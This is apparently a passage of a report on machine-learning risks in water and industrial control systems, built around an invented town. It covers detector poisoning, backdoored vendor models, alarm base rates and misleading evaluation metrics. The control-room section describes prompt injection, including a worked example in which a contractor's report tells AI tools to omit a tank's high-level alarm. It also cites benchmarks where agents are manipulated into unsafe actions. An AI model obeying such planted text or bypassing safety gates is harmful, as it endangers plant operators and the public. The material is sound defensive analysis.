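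Recordings also cannot react to false readings as a plant would. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, therefore used a simulated chemical plant with twenty controllers that respond to sensor readings. Without poisoning, the detector raised 73 to 349 alerts during each of four attacks. After 4 to 11 batches of false readings, it raised none during three of the attacks. During the fourth, it raised 71, but only just before the plant shut down, too late to help.

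These attacks took far more preparation than the number of batches suggests. Because false readings could shut the plant down too early, the researchers used many simulated runs to train extra models that predicted how it would respond. Few attackers could rehearse like this on somebody else's plant. Knowledge of the detector also mattered. In separate tests on artificial signals, false data designed for an autoencoder failed against a different type of neural network in all 70 configurations, although it reduced that network's residuals. This is another reason to keep a detector's design secret.

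### Whether to retrain or freeze the model

A utility can prevent a model from learning from forged readings by never retraining it, but the model then can't adapt to changes such as a new pump or housing estate. Kravchik and colleagues cite tests on two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, where drift made a detector trained on the older data useless. Retraining keeps a model current but also gives an attacker another opportunity to poison it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to keep refining their models with new plant data and to treat data poisoning as a threat.

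As a compromise, the town could retrain only when it knows that something has changed, such as after fitting a pump, instead of every month. It could also hold new records for 90 days before using them, so that staff who discover a break-in within that time can delete the affected data. However, the model would then always be three months behind, and the delay would not protect against an intruder who stays hidden for longer.

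Running a frozen copy beside the retrained detector is probably more useful. In the tank example, the frozen copy would still flag any shortfall above 0.01 m when the retrained one accepted 0.03 m. The copy will raise more false alarms as the plant changes, but when the two disagree, an engineer has a specific discrepancy to investigate. A test by Kravchik and colleagues gives this some indirect support. When they combined two detectors that used different lengths of record, the attacker needed 62 batches of false readings, compared with 8 and 5 for the detectors separately. However, both detectors were retrained, and the signals were artificial.

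### Models and software from outside the utility

A small utility is unlikely to train a model from scratch. It may buy one that a vendor pretrained on other plants' data and fine-tune it on its own records, in which case it inherits any poisoning in the vendor's training data, which it has never seen. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) lists pretraining and routine updates as stages when an attacker could insert a backdoor, and warns that backdoors could spread between facilities.

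Attackers can also target the software around the model. Machine-learning programs rely on shared libraries that outsiders maintain, and an altered library could change a sound model's results. The model file itself can be dangerous, because some common formats, including Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file. Loading such a file from an untrusted source is as risky as running an unknown program. Formats that store only the model's numbers avoid this danger.

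Taking model updates from one good vendor can make each town safer but leave the region more exposed to simultaneous failures. Suppose 200 towns each run their own model, and each model has a 2% chance a year of being successfully attacked. On average, four towns a year would be affected, usually at different times. If all 200 instead take updates from one vendor with a 1% chance a year of compromise, the average falls to two towns a year. But about once a century on average, all 200 models would fail together, and neighbouring towns would have no spare staff to lend.

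### Which controls stop which route

None of the usual controls covers every route.

| Control | What it can stop or reveal | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records, showing where data came from and who changed them | Careless merging; later edits to stored readings | Readings that were false before they reached the historian |
| Signed model files | A file that somebody swapped or altered after signing | A backdoor that was there when the vendor signed |
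| Held-out reference data | A detector that now misses known faults and attacks | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the reference data |
| Approval of each retraining | Sudden changes; training on a known incident | A series of small changes that each look reasonable |
| Software bill of materials | A library with a known flaw | Poisoned data; flaws that nobody has reported |

A digital signature lets the town check that a file is exactly what the vendor issued. The check has to happen before any program loads the file, or code hidden inside could run first.

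Reference data have to include faults and simulated attacks as well as normal operation. Kravchik and colleagues counted poisoning as successful only if the detector still raised no false alarms on clean data, so every detector they successfully poisoned would have passed a test that used only normal records. The town could keep a few dozen recordings of stuck sensors, frozen levels and simulated overflows on a disk away from the historian, and test every new version on them. In the tank example, the frozen-level recording would expose the problem after the second retraining.

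Backdoors are much harder to find this way. Suppose the trigger requires each of three sensors to be within a particular hundredth of its range. If the sensors varied evenly and independently, this would happen by chance about once in a million readings, and a year of minute-by-minute data has only about half a million. Even if the trigger did appear in the data, the test would reveal the backdoor only if a fault that the detector should have caught occurred at the same time.

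Whoever approves a retraining should compare the new version with the original as well as with its predecessor. In the tank example, the limit rises by 0.01 m each month, which might be mistaken for drift, but after two months it is three times its original value. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend testing a model on separate equipment before it goes into service, and keeping a known good state that staff can restore.

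The agencies tell utilities to ask vendors for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. Its minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, so a list can meet the minimum without identifying the model's training data, which a buyer has to ask about separately. CISA and ASD's ACSC also want vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This is useful because a town with one technician is unlikely to discover a backdoor by itself.

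## Language-model assistants and agents in control rooms

An attacker who wants to change how a demand forecaster or an anomaly detector behaves has to alter its live readings, its training records or the model file. A language-model assistant, however, takes instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker may only need to put text where the assistant will read it.

### What the tools do and how far they have got

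Suppliers and researchers want language models to search procedures, summarise alarms, answer questions about stored plant data and draft PLC code. Agents would also call other software, including software that can change settings.

Most current use of language models is in the office. Many utilities are exploring chatbots for customer service, internal engineering support and smoother workflows, according to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group of control-system suppliers. Most suppliers already sell an AI product. The briefing describes one from General Electric that combines turbine sensor data with weather forecasts, power prices and inventories. The briefing also cites a video of a plant operator discussing the plant with a language model. The video is evidence that such a product exists, but not that control rooms use it regularly.

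Tools for the control room are at an earlier stage. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* presents two prototypes from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. eGridGPT connects a language model to a simulation of the grid. Its developers want it to automate outage studies, running 1,000 scenarios in half an hour, and to interpret 1,000 alarms an hour. SEA-IT combines alarms with operating instructions, suggests what is going wrong and asks the operator yes-or-no questions, such as whether to change the output of generators. Kroposki gives no results from a working control room.

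Agents that can act exist mainly in research. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists four such systems for power grids. The publications on three of them report no fixed check on the physical effect of each action, and the fourth system tests its actions in a sandbox first. Neither *TwinGridShield* nor the suppliers' briefing describes a language model changing settings in a live plant.

### Instructions and data in the same channel

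The town's PLC can only process a reading of 3.20 m as a level, even if the number is false. A language model, however, receives its developer's rules, the operator's question and the pages of a manual as one stream of text, with no such separation between data and instructions, so any part of that stream can influence what it does next. Rafy notes that nobody has solved this problem.

In prompt injection, an attacker puts text into a model's input, and the model follows it as an instruction. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types to the model, from indirect injection, in which the attacker hides the text in a document, email or database record that the model reads later. Indirect injection is the greater worry for a utility because the attacker needs no access to the assistant. Rafy suggests that in a control centre the text could arrive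 in an equipment description, a vendor's document, a maintenance ticket or a comment attached to an alarm.

Suppose the town's assistant summarizes alarms on a second screen and uses maintenance reports to explain them. A contractor's report includes an instruction for AI tools to leave out the tank's high-level alarm because it is faulty. A person would find this odd, but the assistant may follow it. If it does, the summary will omit the alarm when the level next passes 4.5 m, and at the fastest filling rate the tank will overflow about 17 minutes later. The alarm still appears on the ordinary SCADA screen, so the attack succeeds only if staff have stopped looking there. If the assistant were instead an agent that could write to the PLC, the same report might lead it to change the level at which the pump stops, and the attack would not depend on fooling staff.

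A hallucinated answer can look the same to the operator as one caused by an attacker. If the operator asks at what level the pump stops, the assistant might answer 4.8 m because that number is plausible, although the manual gives 4.6 m. Excess permission is a different fault, and it can do harm even when the model is right. For example, the assistant may correctly tell an operator that an alarm keeps sounding because its limit is too low. If the assistant can also edit alarm limits, it may raise this one without anyone considering what else depends on it.

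The three problems also need different remedies. Showing the manual page exposes the wrong pump level, but showing the source would not help with the contractor's report, because the report does contain the false statement. Removing the assistant's permission to change settings eliminates the excess permission and limits the damage from the other two problems.

### How often injection works

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested prompt injection on six industrial paperwork tasks, including one in which a model turned sensor logs and technicians' notes into maintenance work orders. The researchers put malicious instructions either inside the source document or at the end of the prompt, then searched the output for signs that the model had followed them. Of 3,000 attempts, 65% succeeded. The success rate was 57% for instructions inside documents, which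 are closer to the town's case.

The choice of model mattered most. Three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) followed the instructions 84% to 90% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 56% of the time. A Claude Sonnet model, which the paper labels both 4.6 and 5, followed them 11% of the time. It followed almost no instructions to abandon its task or leak information, but followed 45% of those to replace a true fact with a false one. For maintenance work orders, this kind of falsification succeeded 97% of the time across the five models.

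Falsification is hard to defend against because false corrections resemble routine ones. Technicians often write that an earlier reading was wrong, and a model that ignored every correction would be useless. In some of the successful attacks, the model may therefore have responded reasonably to a false document. Watson and colleagues recommend checking facts against several sources, which is more promising than trying to recognise suspicious wording.

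GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the open models are about as old, so the overall 65% is out of date as an estimate for leading models. It may still apply to utilities, which could end up with small models that are easier to hijack if they keep them on site for security. According to Kroposki's slides, US grid-security rules currently allow no cloud service, and the laboratory wants a model that runs on the utility's own premises, even on a laptop.

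More capable language models can still be manipulated in simulated control rooms. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave five language-model agents the roles of a nuclear plant's operating team. An attacker could pose as a regulator, manager or vendor, or speak through a compromised helper agent, and had up to ten messages to make the simulated plant lose a critical safety function. The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against four frontier models. Depending on the model, 13 to 18 of the attacks (8.7% to 12.1%) caused the loss of a safety function.

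About a third of the attacks defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four. This is only limited evidence for having different models check each other's decisions, because the recorded attacks were not designed for that arrangement, and an attacker who knew about it could look for messages that deceive several models at once. Adding the same set of guardrails made some models safer and others less safe. The plant was a simplified text simulation, and a rule-based program replaced the human who approves major actions, so the percentages are of little use for predicting results in a real control room.

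*NetInjectBench* (2026), which tested agents that run computer and communication networks, also found that defences based on prompts or a second language model reduced unsafe actions but did not eliminate them. The 84% rate of unsafe proposals under attack in Rafy's paper is a setting in the simulation, not a measurement of how often injection works.

### Agents that ask for a second opinion

In some designs, the agent proposes an action and a separate program, called a gate, decides whether to allow it. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested this design on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. Claude models acted as the agents and handled requests to let the installations export more power. Too much export pushes the voltage above its safe limit.

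The agents often compared the grid's estimated voltages with customers' meter readings without being told to. But an injected note, or a record that listed equipment on the wrong phase of the line, led them to approve unsafe requests. A gate that they could not bypass blocked nearly all of these requests. When Xia offered the gate as an optional tool, the agents used it in 93% to 100% of episodes. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because the gate's errors caused the remaining ones. A utility should still make it compulsory, because an optional check depends on the agent's judgement, which the attacker is trying to corrupt.

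The gate also needs data that the attacker hasn't altered. Xia fed the grid's software false readings consistent enough to pass residual checks. A gate that relied on the same readings as the agent approved 95% of unsafe requests, compared with 3.1% for one that also used independent meters. The gate with independent meters also rejected 22% of safe requests. All the requests were deliberately close to the voltage limit, where mistakes are most likely, so both error rates would probably be lower in ordinary operation.

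### PLC code that compiles but does the wrong thing

Having a language model draft PLC code seems safer than having it operate equipment, because an engineer can inspect the code before installing it. The compiler, which translates the code into a form the controller can run, also rejects malformed programs, but it does not check whether a program does what the plant needs.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, used 301 programming tasks to compare how often model-generated programs compile with how often they behave correctly. They ran each generated program beside a correct one and compared their outputs after every controller cycle. Across eight models and four ways of prompting them, 84% of programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. Compilation caught 1,542 of the 2,690 failures, or 57%.

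The other failed programs compiled. Checking only the final output would have missed 98 of the 157 programs examined more closely that ran but misbehaved, because those 98 went wrong for a few cycles and then recovered. If a program controls a pump or a breaker, a few wrong cycles may be enough to do damage. Models also did worse on longer programs, getting 87% of the shortest tasks right (up to 20 lines in the correct version) but only 49% of those over 80 lines.

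Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Given only the task description, GPT-4o wrote correct programs 73% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues also had each model write five versions, repair compilation errors and choose one version using tests it had written beforehand. This raised the average across all eight models from 75% to 83%, but GPT-5.5 improved only from 84% to 87%.

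*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test in which generated code controls simulated equipment. Its 100 factory tasks involve machines that take time to respond. One generated program closed a gripper, waited a fixed time and raised the lift, leaving the part behind whenever the grip took longer than expected. A program for the town could make the same mistake by opening a valve, waiting ten seconds and starting the pump without checking that the valve had opened.

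The table pools the benchmark's two groups of tasks. Easy tasks involve one basic function, while hard ones involve separate jobs that share equipment.

| Model | Easy cases completed | Hard cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 14% |

The results for GPT-4o are obsolete, and stronger models than GPT-5.5 are now available. The models also had no tools and no chance to test or revise their code, both of which engineers would normally allow. The hard cases are still a serious warning, because GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of runs on those that involved moving machinery. The simulator has not been compared with measurements from real machines, and factory tasks differ from pumping water, so the percentages may not apply to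 a water utility.

Formal verification can in principle catch errors that a compiler misses. It checks mathematically that a program always obeys a given rule, such as never running the pump against a closed valve. But someone has to specify the right rules. In one of Kim's cases, a language model wrote both the program and the rules, and both required the gripper to hold the part until a receiver confirmed having it. The receiver could only confirm after the gripper let go, so the program passed every check but left the machine waiting forever.

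Kim's team tried four workflows that add checks and repairs to GPT-5.5 and found no consistent improvement. On hard machinery tasks, all four did worse than GPT-5.5 alone. The workflows were adapted from published tools and run on limited budgets, so the originals might do better. Chen's team left formal verification out of its tests, and neither benchmark measures what share of errors a verifier catches. For now, it is safest for an engineer to write the rules from the plant's requirements before seeing the program.

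### Why the agencies rule out safety decisions

In their joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They give two main reasons. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself, and a hallucinating model gives operators false information, which could lead to unsafe conditions, damaged equipment or a halt in production. Both reasons concern reliability, so the advice would still apply even if somebody solved prompt injection. The agencies also warn that the models' reasoning is hard to audit, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

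The suppliers' working group draws a similar "bright line". It would bar generative AI from acting alone in the most critical systems and require a human "command broker" to decide on each action. The group mainly argues that a language model can respond differently to the same input, so testing cannot establish what it will do. It considers conventional machine learning deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and would let it act alone even in those systems.

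Determinism is a poor basis for this distinction. Developers can remove much of the randomness from a language model, but it would then give the same wrong answer every time. Several detectors tested on the SWaT water plant missed 30% or more of attack records, and determinism would not make them fit to run a plant alone. A stronger reason to restrict language models is that they accept any text, so nobody can list the possible inputs or test a representative sample of them. The briefing is right to restrict language models, but it is too lenient towards other kinds of machine learning.

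The agencies' advice is also unclear about assistants that influence safety decisions without making them. For example, an assistant that omits an alarm from a summary influences the person who makes the decision.

### The case for read-only assistants

A read-only assistant can read documents and exported plant data but cannot change anything. Operators already struggle with long manuals and floods of alarms, so a tool that finds the right procedure in seconds could prevent harm. An attacker who hides instructions in a maintenance report cannot make the assistant open a valve, so the assistant can harm the process only by misleading somebody.

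CISA and ASD's ACSC support this kind of arrangement. Their example of a well-monitored system is a predictive-maintenance tool that has read-only access to plant data and logs its inputs and outputs. They advise utilities to put AI recommendations through their existing process for approving changes, and to limit the AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also want logs to distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, which would help investigators tell a hijacked agent from a careless operator.

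An assistant with read-only access can still leak confidential data if it can send emails or open web pages, because an injected instruction could make it pass on what it has read. The town should therefore block both actions.

Human approval adds protection only if the operator has something to check the suggestion against. Suppose the town's assistant answers 50 questions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, or one a day. If it shows the relevant paragraph of the manual with each answer, and staff catch nine errors in ten by reading it, one error gets through every ten days. Staff would be much less likely to notice errors if the assistant only asked them a yes-or-no question, as the SEA-IT prototype does.

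In a fictional incident in the suppliers' briefing, an operator follows an AI assistant's advice on how much power a vehicle-charging station may draw. The forecast behind the advice is wrong, and the power line feeding the station overloads and disconnects. A human makes the final decision, as the bright line requires, but has no sign that the forecast is wrong. The fictional investigators conclude that automatically comparing the forecast with live SCADA data would have warned the operator sooner.

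## False alarms and missed events

An automatic warning helps only if the operator takes it seriously, which depends on how many such warnings turn out to be wrong. A detector can raise an alarm when there is no real event (a false positive, or false alarm) or fail to raise one when there is (a false negative). Recall is the share of real events that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. The false-positive rate is the share of normal readings that set off an alarm, and it can be tiny even when nearly every alarm is false.

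### Rare events and frequent scores

The invented town's anomaly detector produces one score a minute, or 525,600 a year. Suppose that 0.1% of normal scores cross the alarm threshold, and that the tank has two real events a year, of which the detector catches 90%. Staff can expect about 526 false alarms and 1.8 true ones a year, or one alarm about every 17 hours. Precision is 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 526), or about 0.3%, which means that roughly one alarm in 290 is real.

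Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for intruders. It follows from Bayes' theorem:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate (the share of scores that belong to real events), r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. When p is as small as 2 in 525,600, f matters far more than r. Perfect recall would raise the town's precision only from 0.34% to 0.38%. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 1 in 292,000.

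People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge how likely an alarm is to be true. In Axelsson's example, a small office network produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a program that flagged all 20 of those records would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. Axelsson also groups the records into 100,000 events a day. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 then produces 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are true.

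The town's calculation counts each false alarm as a separate interruption and each real event as a single alarm. In practice, scores a minute apart are not independent, because a sticking sensor can keep the score high for some time. If false alarms come in runs of 20 minutes and the software merges each run into one, the 526 false alarms a year become about 26, and precision rises to about 6%. The software could also wait for three high scores in a row. If scores were independent, this would cut false alarms to one in about 1,900 years, but it would remove almost none of the 20-minute runs. It would also delay the alarm by two of the 33 minutes that staff have before the tank overflows.

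### How many alarms staff can handle

The usual norms for alarm load come from ISA-18.2, an American standard on managing alarms in process plants, and EEMUA 191, a British guide. Both suggest that one operator can handle about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, or 144 a day. The town's detector adds only 1.4 a day, but a larger utility with 100 such detectors, one for each tank or pump, would get 140 a day from them. That is nearly the operator's whole allowance before counting any ordinary alarms.

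These limits apply to the number of alarms, regardless of how many are true. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm should also signal something that needs a response, and one that is false more than 99% of the time hardly does that. Axelsson points to research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggests that most lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. On that evidence, even the town's 26 merged alarms a year are a problem, because more than nine in ten are false.

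### Setting the threshold

Choosing a threshold means weighing missed events against false alarms, and the cost of a false alarm depends on what the alarm does. Suppose a missed event costs the town $20,000 on average. A false alarm costs $20 in staff time if it only informs an operator, but $5,000 in lost pressure, callouts and a careful restart if it stops the pump automatically.

| Threshold | False alarms a year | Real events caught | Yearly cost if an operator checks each alarm | Yearly cost if each alarm stops the pump |
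|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,628 | 98% | $53,360 | $13.1 million |
| Middle | 526 | 90% | $14,520 | $2.6 million |
| High | 5 | 60% | $16,100 | $41,000 |

The middle threshold is cheapest when an operator decides whether to act on an alarm. When an alarm stops equipment automatically, the high threshold is by far the cheapest of the three, but having no detector would cost the town slightly less, at $40,000 a year for missing both events. These figures are invented, but in general a detector good enough to advise an operator may be far from good enough to trip equipment. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a review of research on industrial intrusion detectors, similarly warn that automatically blocking suspicious network traffic in a plant may do more harm than the suspected attack.

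The operator column also assumes that somebody checks all 526 alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the problem for office networks, where acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. If the town's staff stop checking, the middle threshold catches nothing, and the high threshold becomes the better choice even though it misses more.

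### Test data unlike a real plant

A utility choosing a detector will usually see a published score from a test dataset, which it has several reasons to discount. Lamberts and colleagues examined 609 papers published up to 2021 that proposed industrial detectors. Of the papers that reported recall, at least 20% did not report how the detector performed on harmless data. A program that raises an alarm every minute has perfect recall, so recall means little without a count of false alarms.

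Test data also contain far more attacks than a working plant is likely to see, which raises precision even when the detector is no better. On SWaT, where 12% of the records come from attacks, a detector with the town's error rates (90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate) would have a precision of about 99%. In the town, the same detector's precision would be about 17% if the two events each lasted an hour and every minute were counted separately, or 0.3% if each event were counted once, as an operator would count it.

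Long attacks can distort recall as well. A single attack accounts for 63% of the attack records in SWaT, according to Lamberts and colleagues. A detector that caught only that attack would therefore score 63%, while one that caught only the other 35 would score 37%. One detector they tested, a neural network, scored poorly for this reason although it found most of the attacks.

The labels are uncertain too. An attack on SWaT can take a while to affect the water, and the effects can continue after the attack stops. An alarm during those lingering effects counts as false if the record is labelled normal, even though the plant is still disturbed.

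### Full credit for a single hit

Researchers have often scored detectors with point adjustment, which counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector raises an alarm at any time during it. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) gives a sensible reason for this, arguing that in a real plant it matters whether the detector caught the anomaly, not how many times the score crossed the threshold.

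Point adjustment multiplies hits but not false alarms, so a program that raises alarms at random can score well. Suppose that ten hours of the town's data include a one-hour event, and the program raises alarms in a random 5% of minutes. On average, three of its alarms fall within the event and 27 are false. Its precision is 10%, its recall counted by the minute is 5%, and its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.07. Point adjustment counts all 60 minutes of the event as hits, which raises precision to 69%, recall to 100% and F1 to 0.82.

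Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found the same effect on SWaT. With point adjustment, a program that in effect tossed a coin at each moment scored 0.963, higher than all seven published methods in the comparison, which scored 0.827 to 0.941. Without the adjustment, it scored 0.218, and MERLIN, one of the published methods, fell from 0.934 to 0.217.

A program that raises alarms at random can score well without raising many. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports one that scored 0.96 on WADI, a water-distribution testbed, while flagging only 0.17% of moments. The random program also outscored the study's best real detector on both WADI and SWaT.

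Several replacements keep the sensible part of the idea. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite score for cases where one warning per event is enough. This score counts recall by event but precision by moment, so the random program in the town would score 0.18 instead of 0.82. Another rule, from *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), gives full credit only if the detector flags more than a set share of the event. A third requires the alarm to come soon after the event begins. That would suit the town best, since an alarm in the 32nd minute of filling leaves one minute to act.

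*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random programs can do well on the newer scores. In single runs on six public benchmarks, they mostly could not. Under the rule that requires a set share of hits, a random program scored within 10% of the best real detector on at most 2% of the data series. Under affiliation-F1, which scores alarms by how close they are in time to real events, it did so on at most 11%.

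Under affiliation-F1, the results changed when Lyu let the random program make several attempts and report only its best. It came that close on a quarter of the series with three attempts and on 98% with 41. Results under the share-of-hits rule hardly changed. Researchers who train many versions of a detector and publish the best one may gain a similar advantage, so a buyer should ask how many versions the developers tried.

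Affiliation-F1 did worse on SWaT, which Lyu's benchmarks did not include. Lamberts and colleagues found that, in a single comparison, affiliation-F1 ranked a program that raised alarms at random above two real detectors. They recommend using several scores and plotting the alarms over time. In their tests, a detector based on physical rules led on many scores, but the plot showed so many brief false alarms that they judged it the least usable.

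### Thresholds and attacks known in advance

Many published scores also depend on information that a utility would not have. Sarfraz and colleagues tried every threshold on the test data and reported the best result, a common practice that they say they are not content with. Ozbek and colleagues improved on this by choosing thresholds on separate data, but those data still contained labelled attacks from the same SWaT recordings. The town has no recorded attacks on its tank, so it would have to set the threshold from normal operation and perhaps a few simulated faults, and should expect a worse result.

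Detectors that learn from examples of attacks have a further advantage in tests when researchers split the records at random, because the same kinds of attack then appear in both training and test data. To measure this advantage, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, used data from a small gas-pipeline rig with 35 attacks in seven categories. They retrained three types of detector with one category left out each time, then tested whether the detectors could still detect attacks from that category.

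A random forest caught 97.8% of forged commands that change the controller's parameters when it had trained on that category, but only 2.2% when it had not. A neural network's recall for another category of forged commands also fell, from 90.3% to 6.3%. Precision changed by less than two percentage points, so a buyer who looked only at precision would not have noticed the drop in recall.

The random forest and the neural network still caught almost all of the unfamiliar attacks that misused the network's function codes. They also caught impossible pressure readings, such as 6.9 × 10³¹, but did poorly on a similar attack that mostly sent pressures within the normal range. They could apparently recognise an absurd value without having seen that attack before, but a fixed alarm limit can do that too.

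Training only on normal data avoids this problem, because the detector has no attack examples to memorise. Kus and colleagues note that such detectors generally catch fewer attacks and raise more false alarms. For a utility that cannot predict which attacks it will face, the lower score may still be a more accurate guide to how well a detector will work.

### Simple methods that do as well

Researchers have proposed increasingly complicated neural networks for this task, but it is doubtful that the extra complexity has helped. Sarfraz and colleagues compared them with PCA, a decades-old linear technique.

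| Dataset | Best F1 among the published methods | F1 of PCA |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.810 | 0.833 |
| WADI, all 127 sensors | 0.347 | 0.501 |
| WADI, 112 sensors | 0.571 | 0.655 |

They also trained simple linear models to copy the neural networks, and the copies scored almost the same on SWaT. The copy of GDN, the strongest published network on that dataset, scored 0.808, compared with 0.810 for the original.

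The table slightly favors PCA because each score uses the threshold that worked best on the test data. On a measure that covers all thresholds, GDN scored slightly higher on SWaT, with 0.762 to PCA's 0.744. The evidence therefore supports simple methods matching complicated ones, but not always beating them. The results may also reflect the testbed more than detection in general. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) attributes PCA's success on SWaT to the many linear relations between its sensors and its pumps and valves.

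In tests by Lamberts and colleagues, a program with minimal boundary checks beat four more elaborate detectors on SWaT when judged by one family of time-aware scores. But simple checks can also perform poorly. When Sarfraz and colleagues flagged only readings outside the range seen in training, F1 was 0.231, hardly better than random guessing. A utility has good reason to ask any vendor of a neural network how it compares with PCA and a few well-chosen limits on the same data, especially since staff can understand and maintain the limits.

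Sarfraz and colleagues go further and say researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable. They give little detail, citing a personal communication and another paper. If they are right, small differences between detectors on SWaT, including those in the table, deserve little weight. The large effects, such as a coin toss beating every published method, do not depend on the data being perfect.

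### Evidence from working plants

The critical evaluations described here all use recorded datasets, so none measures how many false alarms a detector raises over a year in a control room. Lamberts and colleagues report that plant operators rarely provide data. Two-thirds of the papers in their review used no public dataset. Some of the private datasets may come from real facilities, but outsiders cannot check the results.

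A utility can collect some of this evidence itself by running a detector silently and logging its alarms, but a short trial leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the town's detector raised no false alarms in 30 days, the true rate could still be as high as about 36 a year. With two real events a year, the month would have only about a 15% chance of including one, so the trial would provide almost no evidence about recall. Someone also has to decide which alarms count as false. If a crew flushes a hydrant and the detector reacts to the sudden flow, it has correctly detected something unusual, but the alarm would still interrupt the operator needlessly.

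### Alarms that an attacker sets off on purpose

An attacker can also exploit false alarms, which takes less skill than evading the detector. To hide that a tank is filling, the attacker must forge 33 consistent sets of readings in a row, but one inconsistent reading is enough to set off an alarm.

*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers caused many false alarms by slightly changing plant data, without altering the process. Cary and Cebul expect that staff would respond by making the detector less sensitive or ignoring it, after which a real attack could go unnoticed. The experiment did not demonstrate this reaction. The idea is much older than machine learning. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are more used to false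 alarms.

Suppose again that the town's detector allows a gap of up to 0.01 m a minute between the level sensor and the flow meters. An attacker disturbs the level reading three times a night for two weeks. That adds 42 alarms to the 20 or so that staff would expect anyway, and a tired technician doubles the limit to 0.02 m a minute. The attacker can now hide a net inflow of 4 m³ a minute instead of 2 m³, so the tank can rise from 4.0 m to the brim in 50 minutes instead of 100 without triggering the detector.

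If the detector can stop equipment, an attacker may only need to cause a false alarm. A forged reading that trips the pump cuts off the flow into the tank, and the attacker can repeat it whenever staff restart the pump. Malware has already caused shutdowns by accident. Cary and Cebul cite reports that in 2014 Havex, a program gathering information about an industrial plant, triggered an emergency shutdown. In 2017, faulty malware at a Saudi oil and gas plant put the safety system into its fail-safe state and stopped the process. Neither case involved a learned detector. Without the Saudi shutdown, the attackers could have gained access to the safety controllers and caused physical damage.

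The town can make both kinds of attack harder. Staff should record the cause of each false alarm and treat an unexplained increase as possible tampering before changing the threshold. Requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm the reading before the pump stops would prevent one forged reading from cutting off the supply. But the pump would then keep running in a real emergency if the second sensor had failed.

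## Malfunction without an attacker

It makes sense to say that a learned component malfunctions when its output is wrong, late or missing in a way that matters to the plant, although nobody has tampered with it. A pump malfunctions when it stops pumping, and an ordinary program when it departs from what its programmers specified. Neither test suits a learned component well, because nobody wrote down what it should output for every input. The town's demand forecaster, for example, can run exactly as its developers built it and still leave the tank short of water.

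### Five ways the town's components can fail

Suppose a bottling factory opens in the town and adds production lines gradually. Its daily water use rises by 10 m³ each week and reaches 200 m³ after 20 weeks, a tenth of the town's typical demand. The forecasting model, trained on last year's records, still predicts 2,000 m³ a day. The town's daily use normally varies by about 100 m³, so for weeks no single error looks unusual, but by week 20 the tank ends the day a metre lower than planned.

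This is drift, and it is hard to deal with because it is slow. PJM notes that staff may not know when a gradual decline has become bad enough to retrain a model or switch to a backup, and that dashboards help only if somebody has time to act on them. PJM built an anomaly detector for bids in one of its markets and relied on volunteers to watch it. When the market data changed, the detector's displays became inaccurate or stopped working, and the volunteers could not keep up with the repairs. Drift can also be sudden, as when PJM's weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4% during the COVID-19 restrictions of March to May 2020.

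Inputs outside the training range cause a different error. Suppose the hottest day in the forecaster's records was 8°C warmer than a typical summer day, and the town used 2,320 m³ of water, 16% more than usual. A drought then brings a day 14°C warmer than typical. A linear model extends its line and predicts 2,560 m³. A random forest averages the outcomes of past days, so it cannot predict more than 2,320 m³ however hot it gets. Actual use could be lower than either figure if the council has banned garden watering, since neither model was trained on data from a ban.

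A burst main is also unfamiliar to the learned valve controller and could cause it to respond wrongly. When the water level falls, the controller opens the inlet valve to restore it, and more water runs out through the broken pipe.

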